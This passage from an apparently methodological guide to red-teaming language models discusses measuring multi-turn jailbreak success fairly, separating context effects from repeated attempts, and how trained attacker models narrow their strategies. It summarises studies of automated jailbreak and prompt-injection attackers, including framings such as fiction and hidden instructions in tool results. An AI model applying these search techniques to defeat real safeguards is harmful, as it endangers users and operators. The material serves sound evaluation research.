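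Balancing the order of the probes spreads carry-over among them but does not remove it. Suppose each of the four probes succeeds 40% of the time at the start of a conversation and 10% of the time after any other probe. Each probe then averages a 17.5% success rate. The comparison between them is fair, but all four rates are less than half the 40% rate in a new chat.

The comparison can also be unfair if one probe affects the others more than they affect it. Suppose all four probes succeed 40% of the time, but D is so blatant that any probe later in the sequence succeeds only 10% of the time. A, B and C each come after D in two of the four sequences, so their averages fall to 25%. D can't come after itself, so its average stays at 40%. D then looks like the most effective probe, even though the others succeed just as often when they don't come after it.

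Balancing also does not cover every possible history. A could follow any of 16 ordered sets of earlier probes, including no probes, and the four sequences use only four of these. The target's replies also vary the history, since B followed by a refusal is different from B followed by compliance. If the target reacts only to a particular combination, such as two refusals in a row, the balanced average may hardly show it.

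Testers can recover some of this information by reporting the results for each position. The first probe in a conversation has no history, so the quarter of each probe's attempts that come first give its success rate in a fresh context. If that rate differs clearly from the rate in later positions, the average across all four positions describes neither situation, and the tester should send the probes in separate conversations.

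## Separating the effect of context from the effect of more attempts

Most studies of multi-turn attacks compare a whole conversation with a single message. A ten-turn conversation gives the attacker ten attempts as well as added context, so the extra attempts alone may explain its higher success rate. Sending the same test prompt with and without the earlier conversation measures the effect of context directly.

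### What repetition achieves on its own

If a probe succeeds with probability $p$ in a fresh context, all of $k$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a study reports that single messages succeed 5% of the time and ten-turn conversations succeed 40% of the time. Ten independent attempts in fresh chats, each with a 5% chance of success, would also produce at least one success about 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10}$), so the eightfold increase is not evidence of a context effect.

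*AutoAdv* (2025), which presents an automated attack program, reports a success rate of 35% for single messages and 86% for five-turn conversations, and attributes the improvement to the program adapting during the conversation. But with a 35% chance each, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 88% of the time. The conversation may still have helped, because the 88% assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed.

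### Why an average success rate misleads

The formula applies to each probe separately. Suppose half the probes in a test succeed 10% of the time and the other half never succeed. The average is still 5%, but at least one of ten tries succeeds for about 65% of the first half and none of the second, or 33% of all probes. A multi-turn rate of 40% would be 7 points above the rate from repetition. For any number of tries above one, variation between probes makes repetition less successful than the formula predicts from the average. A tester who uses the average can therefore miss a real context effect.

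Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this kind of variation in two versions of Llama 2. They collected 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts under many settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with the temperature. The added randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, while some that had almost never succeeded began to do so occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average for a single reply, but the occasional successes raised the number of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 replies.

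Estimating $p$ separately for each probe avoids this problem but is unreliable when the tester has too few attempts. A probe that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts. A tester who then estimates its rate as zero will predict no successes in 1,000 attempts, when at least one is almost certain. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 attempts per request to predict how many requests would succeed within 1,000. Estimating each request's rate separately gave predictions that were wrong by 12 percentage points on average. Modelling how the success rates varied across requests reduced the error to 1.7 points.

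Feng and colleagues also found that the number of attempts can change which of two attacks works better. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than the other on a single attempt but a higher one by 15 attempts.

For the ten or so tries in a typical conversation, testers don't need a model of the variation. They can send each probe $n$ times in fresh contexts, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the successes $c$. The chance that $k$ of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is

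$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If a probe succeeds once in 20 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten tries is 50%, because the one success is equally likely to fall in either half of the attempts. Putting p = 1/20 into the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^10, would give 40%. The average of the first estimate over all the probes is the rate that a ten-turn conversation has to exceed to suggest that context adds something beyond more attempts.

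### Do conversations beat repeated single messages?

In August 2025, Yang and colleagues reported in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* that multi-turn attacks were roughly equivalent to resampling single-turn attacks, which means trying them again for a new reply. This comparison allowed for what an attacker can learn from the target's refusals. They ran automated attacks on versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, using StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests with its own scoring method.

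Repeating a request without changing it can often succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. An earlier study gave 17 specialised attacks about 50 tries per request, and the best reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap means little. Many of the 160 requests were also not really harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so the 83% figure makes the model look less safe than it was.

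*David vs. Goliath* (2026) compared the two formats more directly by training an attacker model to make another AI agent misuse its tools. The attacker's success rate peaked during training at 73.1% when it could send only one message and at 77.4% when it could send up to three. The single-message attacker was allowed to write more text but settled on short messages. The comparison covers only one kind of task, and the 4-point difference between the training peaks could easily be due to chance.

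In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested single-turn and multi-turn methods on the same targets and scored them with the same judge. The multi-turn methods did much better against one of the targets. The table shows results for the best of three single-turn methods and the best of four ready-made multi-turn programs on requests from HarmBench.

| Target | Best single-turn method | Best multi-turn program |
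|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5% | 38.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.8% | 40.9% |

Single messages did better than multi-turn attacks on two of the targets, but they hardly ever worked on gpt-oss-20b. The 37-point gap is evidence against the equivalence that Yang and colleagues found only if both kinds of attack made about the same number of calls to the target. Even then, context might not explain the gap, because the multi-turn programs also wrote different messages.

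### How much of an attack's success is search?

Multi-turn attacks differ in how many tries they use. Most retry a message that fails, and some abandon the conversation and start again, so a five-turn attack may call the target far more than five times. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, rebuilt five published attack programs from interchangeable parts to control these differences. They first ran each program with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every program to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

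The table shows success rates against GPT-5 on 159 HarmBench requests. In the last column, a success had to satisfy all three of the study's judges.

| Program | 50 exchanges, own judge | 10 exchanges, own judge | 10 exchanges, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
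| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

CoA's success rate fell 35 points when it had fewer exchanges, so much of its original success came from extensive searching. FITD barely needed the extra exchanges, but the other judges accepted few of its successes. Crescendo ranked last under the original conditions and second under equal ones. Comparing the published rates would lead to almost the opposite conclusion about which attacks work best.

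Zhang and colleagues then started from Crescendo and swapped parts of the programs, keeping the budget and the judge fixed. Changing the part that writes the messages made the most difference. Changing the rules for revising a failed message and for deciding when to retry, restart or stop had moderate effects.

MT-JailBench shows that the budget alone can account for differences of 20 or 30 points, as large as many of the gains that studies credit to conversation. It doesn't show whether conversations keep an advantage over single messages at an equal budget, because all five programs use conversations.

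### Feedback is different from context

Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two most successful programs under equal conditions, both write each new message after reading the target's last reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be why both programs did well. Learning from the replies would help an attacker even if the target forgot the whole conversation.

Testers can separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of context by letting the attacker read every reply but starting a fresh context for each new message.

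| Attack | Probes with at least one success |
|---|---|
| One message, one try | 5% |
| The same message in ten fresh contexts | 33% |
| Ten fresh contexts, with the message revised after each reply | 45% |
| Ten turns in one conversation | 52% |

Here repetition adds 28 points, feedback adds 12 and keeping everything in one conversation adds 7. If a study reported only the first and last rows, all 47 points would appear to come from the conversation. Even the 7 points are not purely an effect of context, because an attacker writes different messages when it can refer back to earlier ones. Confirming a context effect would still require a paired test with a fixed last message.

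In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested which turns of successful conversations the target needed. They removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation where the target wrote new replies. On average, about half of the messages were enough to reach the same score from the judge. In two-turn conversations, the last message alone was enough more than half the time. Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may still have needed the removed turns to discover what to ask later, even though the target didn't need them as context.

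He et al. took conversations in which the attack had succeeded, removed one earlier turn at a time, and sent the same final message again. The attack failed after 47.1% of these removals.

Both studies suggest that roughly half the turns matter as context, but chance biases their results in opposite directions. Wei and colleagues tried several shortened versions of each conversation and used the shortest one that worked. Each version was another chance to succeed by luck, so they probably overestimated how much of the history was unnecessary. He and colleagues started with conversations that had succeeded, some of which would have failed if rerun unchanged. If the final message succeeds 70% of the time after the full history, 30% of removals will appear to break the attack even if the removed turn had no effect. Rerunning the full conversation several times would have shown how large this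 error was.

### Success against the number of queries

The number of turns also doesn't measure the advantage an attacker gains by learning from many earlier tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, counted every query that an attack sent to the target, including those used to train the attacker. They used reinforcement learning to train a small attacker model on three tasks: getting the target to take back a correct answer, to go against a preference the user had stated earlier, and to produce a given harmful text.

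After a few thousand queries, the attacker succeeded 45%, 19% and 77% of the time on the three tasks, averaged over five target models. On the first task, a set of fixed tests written in advance succeeded 0% to 1.4% of the time on four of the five targets. An attacker trained on existing conversations instead averaged about 10% on the first task and 13% on the harmful texts, and needed 10 to 100 times as much data. Those conversations could be reused for any number of tasks, while the more successful attacker had to send new queries for each task.

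Huang and colleagues trained one version of the attacker to write one turn and another to write two. The averages above use the better version for each target. On harmful texts, the one-turn attacker did better on four of the five targets, by 41 to 66 points, and about equally well on the fifth. On stated preferences, the two-turn attacker did better on all five, by 2 to 9 points. The results for correct answers were mixed.

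The harmful-text results don't show that a second turn makes a target safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that training is harder with more turns because it is less clear which turn led to a success, and that the untrained attacker may favour direct approaches. Adding turns also used up the budget faster. In a further test on one target, they trained attackers to write one, two or three turns. Both the success rate and the success per query fell as turns were added.

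Only the harmful-text task compared one turn in a fresh context with a longer conversation. The other two tasks began with an existing exchange, so even the one-turn attacker had a history to work with. This may partly explain why extra turns seemed to matter less in those tasks.

### Many fresh starts or fewer long conversations

A campaign with a fixed number of calls has to divide them between starting again and continuing. Let $s(d)$ be the chance that a conversation of $d$ turns succeeds. With a budget of $B$ calls, the tester can run $B/d$ conversations, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

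$$1 - \bigl(1 - s(d)\bigr)^{B/d}$$

Suppose a tester can make 60 calls to a model for one probe. Using them for $d$-turn conversations instead of single-turn attempts gives a better chance of success if $s(d)$, the chance that a $d$-turn conversation succeeds, is greater than $1 - (1 - s(1))^d$, the chance that at least one of $d$ separate single-turn attempts succeeds.

| Turns per conversation | Conversations | Success per conversation | At least one success |
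|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2% | 70% |
| 5 | 12 | 15% | 86% |
| 10 | 6 | 20% | 74% |

Each ten-turn conversation is the most likely to succeed, but five-turn conversations make better use of the budget. The best length also depends on which resource is limited. Because each call includes all the earlier text, a ten-turn conversation that grows by 500 tokens a turn processes about 27,500 tokens, while ten single-turn conversations process only 5,000. A tester who pays by the token therefore has more reason to start a new conversation than to continue an old one.

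PAIR, an automated attack that Chao and colleagues published in 2023, is an early example of this choice. It runs many separate streams in parallel, and in each one an attacker model revises its message a few times. Chao and colleagues favoured many short streams because later revisions brought diminishing returns. But the target receives every message in a fresh context, so He and colleagues class PAIR as a single-turn method. Its results concern how long to keep using feedback and provide little evidence about how long a conversation should be.

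A new attempt can reuse the same plan. Zhang and colleagues compared repeated runs of one fixed approach, with some randomness in the wording, against runs that each followed a different prepared plan. Most of the fixed approach's successes came within the first few runs, and the varied plans eventually matched its results.

Continuing a failed conversation can waste calls if its history makes further attempts less likely to succeed. Wei and colleagues gave failed five-turn attacks another five turns. For one program, continuing with the full history raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 points across six targets, while continuing with a shortened history raised it by 17.4. However, the second option used more calls to the target, because it had to find a suitable shortened history. Neither option started over with no history, which would be the natural alternative for a tester with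 calls left.

The best division also varies from probe to probe. In the earlier example, where half the probes succeed 10% of the time and half never do, 20 fresh attempts find a success for about 88% of the first half. More fresh attempts would add very little, because most of the remaining probes never succeed in a fresh context. It is sensible to give every probe some fresh attempts, then use the rest of the budget on conversations for those that have failed. This plan is good for finding weaknesses, but it measures the context effect poorly because only the hardest probes are tested in conversations.

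### Rules for a fair comparison

For a fair comparison, the multi-turn and single-message attackers need the same number of calls to the target, including retries, abandoned conversations and any calls used to train the attacker. If a study counts a ten-turn conversation as successful when any of its ten replies is harmful, the single-message attacker should get ten attempts too. In the main results of *SEMA-Auto*, a paper on training a multi-turn attacker, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge only the final reply. They separately report the share of conversations with a harmful reply at any turn.

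The attackers also need equal feedback. If the multi-turn attacker can read each reply and a judge's score before writing again, the single-message attacker should also see the reply and score from each fresh attempt before writing the next. Otherwise, a difference in results could come partly from what the attacker learned, not just from the effect of context on the target.

The same judge should score both sides of the comparison, preferably not the judge used to decide when the attack stops. The *SEMA-Auto* paper warns that a program that stops as soon as its judge accepts a reply may be exploiting the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies, it will accept at least one out of ten harmless replies about 10% of the time. Giving both sides the same number of attempts keeps this error similar, but a second judge still needs to check the replies that the first one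 accepted.

Testers should report results for each probe as well as the overall rate. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack several times with no chat history and calculating a success rate for each. Testers can do the same for conversations to see which probes succeed more often with a history and which only need more attempts.

Grouping the results by kind of attack can be just as informative. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether AI agents would make payments they should have refused. At the middle three difficulty levels, single messages succeeded 10 times in about 38,000 attempts and conversations 130 times in about 36,000, a rate about 14 times as high. But 112 of the 130 successes belonged to one category of attack and came from a single cluster of sessions. In all the other categories combined, single messages succeeded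 0.02% of the time and conversations 0.05%.

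## Keeping an automated search from repeating itself

Most successes in *APort Vault* came from one category of attack. An automated search can become just as lopsided even when every probe goes to a fresh context, because an attacker model that learns from its successes sends more and more probes like the ones that worked.

### How an attacker model narrows

In a typical training loop, the attacker writes a batch of probes for each harmful request, the target answers them, and a judge marks each reply as a success or a failure. Training makes the successful probes more likely and the failed ones less likely. The next batch contains more probes like the successful ones, so these receive even more of the rewards. A kind of probe the attacker has never tried receives no reward, and becomes less likely to appear by chance as the favoured kinds fill the batch.

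Several recent attackers train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. If the reward $r_i$ is 1 when probe $i$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the training signal for that probe is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the probes written for the same request. If 4 of 16 probes succeed, each success gets a signal of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The formula ignores whether the four successes resemble one another. When all 16 succeed, the signal is zero for all of them, so the attacker gains nothing by finding another approach that also works.

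A small advantage can grow quickly. Suppose an attacker uses two kinds of probe equally often, and one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. In a simplified model, each kind's share of the next round equals its share of the last round's successes:

$$q_{n+1} = \frac{0.6\,q_n}{0.6\,q_n + 0.5\,(1 - q_n)}$$

The share $q$ of the stronger kind of attack rises from 50% to 86% after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. Over those twenty rounds, the campaign's success rate rises only from 55% to just under 60%, and the search almost stops testing the weaker kind, which works half the time.

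An attacker can also narrow its range of probes without any training if its prompt contains past successes as examples, as in one of Perez and colleagues' methods. It tends to write probes similar to those examples, and the successful ones can become the next examples. FLIRT, a method Mehrabi and colleagues published in 2023, also keeps a growing list of successful attacks in the attacker's prompt. According to Beutel and colleagues, FLIRT ranks these attacks partly by diversity, which should slow the narrowing.

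Narrowing caused by a stored record of past attacks is easier to undo than narrowing caused by training. If the tester deletes or replaces the examples in the record, the same attacker model can search widely again. Training changes the model itself, so the tester has to go back to a saved version or train it further. To find out which kind of narrowing has occurred, the tester can run the attacker with an empty record. If it still writes the same few kinds of probe, the narrowing comes from the model itself.

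Reading past attempts can still make an attacker more effective. *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming* (Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues, 2025) compared six tactics on 100 harmful questions and four older chat models. A judge model scored each reply from 1 (least harmful) to 5. In one tactic, the attacker read its earlier attempts and the target's replies before writing the next message, while the target received every message in a fresh context. The most harmful reply in five attempts scored 1.84 on average, compared with 1.07 for asking the question directly once.

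In another tactic, the attacker hid its aim at first and adjusted its messages within a single five-turn conversation. This averaged 1.74, so keeping the target in the same conversation was no better on average than letting only the attacker remember earlier attempts. The most effective tactic tried five candidate messages at every turn and continued from the one that drew the most harmful reply. It averaged 2.07 but needed about five times as many calls to the target. The extra attempts probably explain part of each tactic's gain over the direct question. The scores also measure harm rather than variety, so an attacker could reach them by rewording one idea five times.

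### Varied wording, the same strategy

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a method developed at Microsoft that trains an attacker and a target in alternation. The attacker learns to draw out harmful replies, and the target learns to refuse them while still answering harmless requests. When the researchers trained only the attacker, against GPT-4.1, one version's success rate with single messages rose from 23.3% to 79.1% on requests that it had not trained on. But its attacks became less varied, relying on a few framings, mostly fiction.

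Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to restore variety by keeping the attacker's word choices more random. One version received a bonus for randomness when its word choices became too predictable. Another used OPEFO, a method that balances updates that increase randomness against those that reduce it. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks per request, and the researchers assessed the variety of those attacks with two measures. Self-BLEU measures shared wording, so a lower score means more variety. Embedding distance compares the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent the texts' meaning, and a higher score means more variety.

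| Training | Success rate | Self-BLEU | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Randomness bonus | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The bonus improved both measures of variety but lowered the success rate by about 10 points. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they found that the changes were mainly superficial. The attacker still placed nearly every request inside a harmless-looking fictional or professional scenario. A slightly larger bonus made the attacker's output incoherent. They concluded that the reward probably has to encourage different strategies, not just different words.

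The comparison left out the untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much variety training removed. All three attackers trained against a fixed target, so an attacker's attacks can become less varied even when the target isn't learning to block them.

A narrow attacker may also leave gaps in the target that trains against it. The best target trained with AdvGRPO failed on 4.7% of HarmBench requests, down from 18.8% before training. On a collection of jailbreaks shared online, it still failed 24.0% of the time, down from 39.3%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the weaker result, but they did not test this by training a target against more varied attacks.

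### When diversity fell

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports three runs of a simpler version of the same process, which measured the loss of diversity from the start of training. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, both open models. Each round updated the attacker twice and then the target once. The reward depended only on whether an attack succeeded.

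After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests not used in training. Tava calculated the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request, then divided it by the same average for the untrained attacker. A ratio of 0.75 means that the attacker has lost a quarter of its original diversity.

Before training, Tava fixed a criterion for calling this a loss of diversity. The ratio and its whole 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75. The attacker also had to remain effective, with a first-attempt success rate at least 10 points above its starting rate and few invalid attacks. The target had to have completed at least two updates without refusing many more harmless requests. These conditions keep a broken attacker, or a target that refuses everything, from counting as evidence. Tava checked the criterion after rounds 4, 8 and 12.

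| After round | Diversity ratio, runs 1 / 2 / 3 | First-attempt success, runs 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 / 0.84 / 0.79 | 42% / 4% / 35% |
| 8 | 0.67 / 0.77 / 0.79 | 92% / 38% / 58% |
| 12 | 0.63 / 0.61 / 0.63 | 85% / 58% / 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. Run 1 narrowly missed it at round 8, when its confidence interval reached 0.754. Diversity fell unevenly. The ratio rose to 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and to 1.66 after the second update in run 2. It first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11 in the three runs, but the confidence intervals did not stay below 0.75 for three updates in a row until near the end.

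The agreement between these results makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is. Tava decided to end training after seeing that all three intervals were below 0.75 at update 22, partly because of the budget. Stopping at a favourable moment can exaggerate an effect. The attacks had also grown longer, and longer attacks tend to have smaller embedding distances even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final ratios were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Their intervals were all below 1, so the attacks had still become less varied, but none was wholly below 0.75.

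The attacks became more successful as their diversity fell, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.91 in the three runs. But both also changed steadily with the amount of training, so the correlations don't show that either change caused the other.

### Does a changing target keep the search wide?

A target that learns to refuse the current attacks might force the attacker to find new ones, or it might block so many that only a few kinds still work. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared a run in which the target kept learning with one in which it stayed frozen. In a third run, the target kept learning but the attacker learned at half the usual rate. To compare the attackers fairly, Tava scored their attacks on the 26 test requests against the original target.

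| | Learning target | Frozen target | Learning target, slower attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity ratio after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity ratio after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Success rate after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success rate after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker facing a frozen target lost diversity first, but by update 24 the attacker facing a learning target had lost nearly as much. Tava concludes that updating the target delayed the loss by about six attacker updates but did not prevent it.

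The finding that updating the target did not prevent narrowing is well supported, since the attackers also narrowed in all three earlier runs. It is less certain that the updates delayed narrowing, because each condition had only one run. The first two conditions had identical settings until after the second attacker update, yet their diversity ratios already differed by 0.16. The three earlier runs also had a learning target, and their ratios first fell below 0.75 at updates 10 to 12, hardly later than in the run with a frozen target. But their ratios at update 12 were still 0.70 to 0.76, well above 0.496, so the learning target may have had some effect. Each target update was also small, at about 12 training steps, and heavier retraining might do more.

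*Active Attacks* presents a method for generating varied attacks, based mainly on retraining the target. It argues that attackers often keep returning to the same few successes, even when trained with methods designed to encourage variety, because finding a high reward discourages further exploration. The method therefore gives the target safety training at intervals, and the attacker adapts as the target changes. The drawback for a tester is that attacks found late in the search exploit weaknesses in a retrained model, so the tester must try them again on the version that people will use.

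In the follow-up study, when the target was learning, the attacker's most common four-word opening appeared in at most 16% of attacks in each of updates 7 to 11 and in at least 83% in each of the last four updates. Over the last six updates, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time and other attacks 52%. The attacker had nearly abandoned attacks that still worked about half the time, as in the invented example with rates of 60% and 50%.

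It isn't clear why the common attacks had an advantage. They may have exploited a real weakness in the target, or they may have drawn replies that the judge was more likely to misclassify. Tava used one judge and did not have people check its decisions. None of the runs changed the reward, so the study supports but doesn't prove the explanation that rewarding only success causes narrowing.

Success also rose before diversity fell. After eight updates against the learning target, the attacker succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 92% of the test requests, while its diversity ratio was 1.105. A tester who saves the attacker at regular intervals could collect attacks from earlier versions, which may be more varied than those from the final version. The best version to use will probably differ between runs, since diversity fell much sooner in the run with a frozen target.

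### Rewarding difference from past attacks

In a 2024 study, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI introduced one of the main remedies, which is to give the attacker varied goals and reward it for reaching them in varied ways. A language model first generates a long list of goals, or extracts them from existing red-teaming data, and writes a question for judging each one, such as whether the reply explains how to commit a particular crime. A separate attacker model then trains on these goals one at a time. Because the list supplies the subjects, the attacker can't satisfy the judging questions by settling on one easy subject.

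The goals do not stop the attacker from using the same trick on every subject. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it make five attempts at each goal during training. It could read its earlier attempts and received a larger reward when the new one was less similar to them. For the attempts after the first, the reward was

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{difference}} \times R_{\text{length}}, \qquad R_{\text{difference}} = 1 - \max_t \text{sim}(p_t, p_{\text{new}})$$

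where $\text{sim}$ is the similarity between the new attack's embedding and that of an earlier attack $p_t$. Multiplying the terms means that a successful attack earns little if it closely repeats an earlier one. The length term lowers the reward for long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise look original by adding irrelevant text.

Two attacks on different subjects can have distant embeddings even when they use the same trick. In another version, Beutel and colleagues removed the part of the embedding associated with the goal before comparing attacks, so that the reward depended more on style and tactics. They compared these methods on attempts to draw unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo. The last two columns give embedding distances, where higher numbers mean more variety.

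| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting an attacker without extra training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals and reward for difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with difference measured by style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

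An attacker trained only for success almost always succeeded, but it nearly always used the same approach. An attacker trained with separate goals and a reward for stylistic difference had almost ten times the style diversity, but its success rate was 17 percentage points lower. Results varied a good deal across the three runs of each trained method.

The table overstates how well the separate goals worked, because it counts a reply as a success if a general moderation filter flags it. When replies were judged by the question written for the assigned goal, the attacker succeeded only 15% of the time with separate goals and 3% with the added reward for difference. It had mostly learned to get other kinds of unsafe replies. A tester who assigns a thousand goals should therefore check the replies against those goals before assuming that the campaign has tested a thousand kinds of harm.

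The goals mattered more in a second task, where the attacker hid instructions in web pages and tool results to make the target do something the user had not asked for. The question for each goal was the only measure of success in this task, so the attacker could not earn a reward by reaching an easier goal. The version that measured difference by style succeeded 35% of the time and had a style diversity of 0.62.

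### Novelty rewards and archives

The novelty reward in the table comes from a method that Hong and colleagues published in 2024. It gives the attacker a lower reward for attacks that resemble those in earlier batches, which encourages it to try new ones. But in experiments by Beutel and colleagues, the method's success rate varied widely between runs, and a human reader would find the attacks fairly similar even when their measured diversity seemed high. The attacker may learn to score well on novelty without varying its attacks much, just as it may learn to satisfy the judge.

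Adding such a term can also make training unreliable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at NVIDIA to attack any goal described in words. A larger language model supplied examples of each goal and ways to disguise the request, which gave the attacker 36,220 varied training prompts. Its success rate rose from 34% to 85% on kinds of goal included in its training and from 21% to 29% on kinds that were not. When the researchers added a reward for diversity, some runs produced attackers whose attacks were more varied and succeeded more often on the unfamiliar goals. Other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. A team that uses such a term therefore has to plan for several training runs and expect to discard some.

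Padmakumar and colleagues also found that the trained attackers with higher success rates tended to produce more varied attacks. The correlations in Tava's runs were negative, but Tava followed each attacker as it trained, while Padmakumar and colleagues compared several trained attackers. In both projects, the untrained attacker's output was more varied than that of the final or best trained version, though only slightly in Padmakumar and colleagues' study.

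An archive keeps the search varied by dividing possible attacks into cells, for example one for each combination of subject and tactic, and storing the best attack found in each. A new attack can replace only the one already in its cell, so a very successful attack in one cell can't push out a weaker one in another. The search creates new attacks by altering stored ones and tries to fill the empty cells. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known example in language-model testing.

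The drawback of an archive is that many attempts go to cells where attacks rarely work. Suppose there are 100 cells, and attacks succeed 60% of the time in one of them and 5% of the time in the others. If a search makes all 1,000 attempts in the best cell, it gets about 600 successes, all of one kind. If it makes ten attempts in each cell, it gets about 56 successes, spread over about 41 cells. The success rate falls from 60% to under 6%, even though the search finds far more kinds of failure.

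Beutel and colleagues point out that this approach requires people to choose the dimensions of diversity. If nobody includes the request's language as a dimension, the archive may never record that the target fails in Swahili. An archive can also hold 100 successful attacks without anyone noticing that most of them exploit the same fault.

Some methods avoid learned preferences by combining requests and tactics at random from large public collections. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes WildTeaming as an example and contrasts it with attackers that find a narrow range of attacks by trial and error. Because the choice is random, past successes neither bias nor improve it. Researchers at Capital One have proposed a method that still uses public requests and tactics but learns how to combine them, which could narrow the range of attacks somewhat. Developers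 can also give the attacker several sets of written instructions so that it starts in different places.

### Measuring diversity

Embedding distance takes little enough compute to calculate after every update, and testers can use it to notice when a search is starting to repeat itself. However, it depends on the embedding model and on the attacks' length and subject as well as their tactics. Measures based on wording can miss narrowing completely. In Tava's follow-up, the share of three-word sequences that differed between attacks on the same request barely changed during training, while the embedding distance fell by as much as half. The attacks shared few such sequences from the start, so the wording measure had almost no room to change.

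Counting the categories a search reaches shows more clearly what it has missed, but the result depends on which categories the tester counts. At the end of Tava's first study, all three attackers could get at least one success on every test request within eight attempts, so they covered all the requests. But run 1 had become very narrow in its tactics, with 79% of its successful training attacks using hypothetical or fictional framing. In run 3 the most common tactic accounted for only 32%, although both attackers had lost almost the same amount of embedding diversity. The tactic labels are only a rough guide because they came from an automated comparison with seven short descriptions.

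A campaign usually aims to find different weaknesses, so the most useful measure is the number of distinct failures. Successful probes count as one failure if the same fault in the target explains them all. Suppose a dental clinic's booking assistant should never reveal one patient's appointments to another person. A search produces ten successful probes, including a long email from a worried mother, a request in Portuguese from a husband, and a request in rhyme from a grandson. Their embeddings are far apart, but all ten work because the assistant reveals appointments to anyone who claims to be a relative. They count as one failure, and a proper identity check would stop them all.

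Another search sends three prompts, asking who has the 3 p.m. appointment, who had it yesterday and who cancelled it. The questions are nearly identical, but the answers come from the live calendar, the archive and the cancellation list. If each of these sources has its own faulty permissions, the prompts have found three failures. A diversity score based on wording or embeddings would rank this search well below the first one.

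Counting distinct failures takes more work because somebody has to find out why each probe succeeded. A developer can repair one fault and rerun all the successful probes. Those that stop working probably depended on that fault, and the rest need another explanation. An outside tester who can't change the target has to group the probes by judgement, and two testers may group them differently. Neither of Tava's studies counted distinct failures, so they show that the attackers' messages became more alike but not how many weaknesses the attackers stopped finding.

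## Planning the phases and briefing the testers

Instructions can narrow what a campaign tests. The crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's assistant in 2022 were told not to raise several topics in one conversation, so their attacks contain little evidence of how a test on one subject affects a later test on another. Some competitions give no points for attacks that exceed a set number of turns, which discourages the long conversations in which some weaknesses appear.

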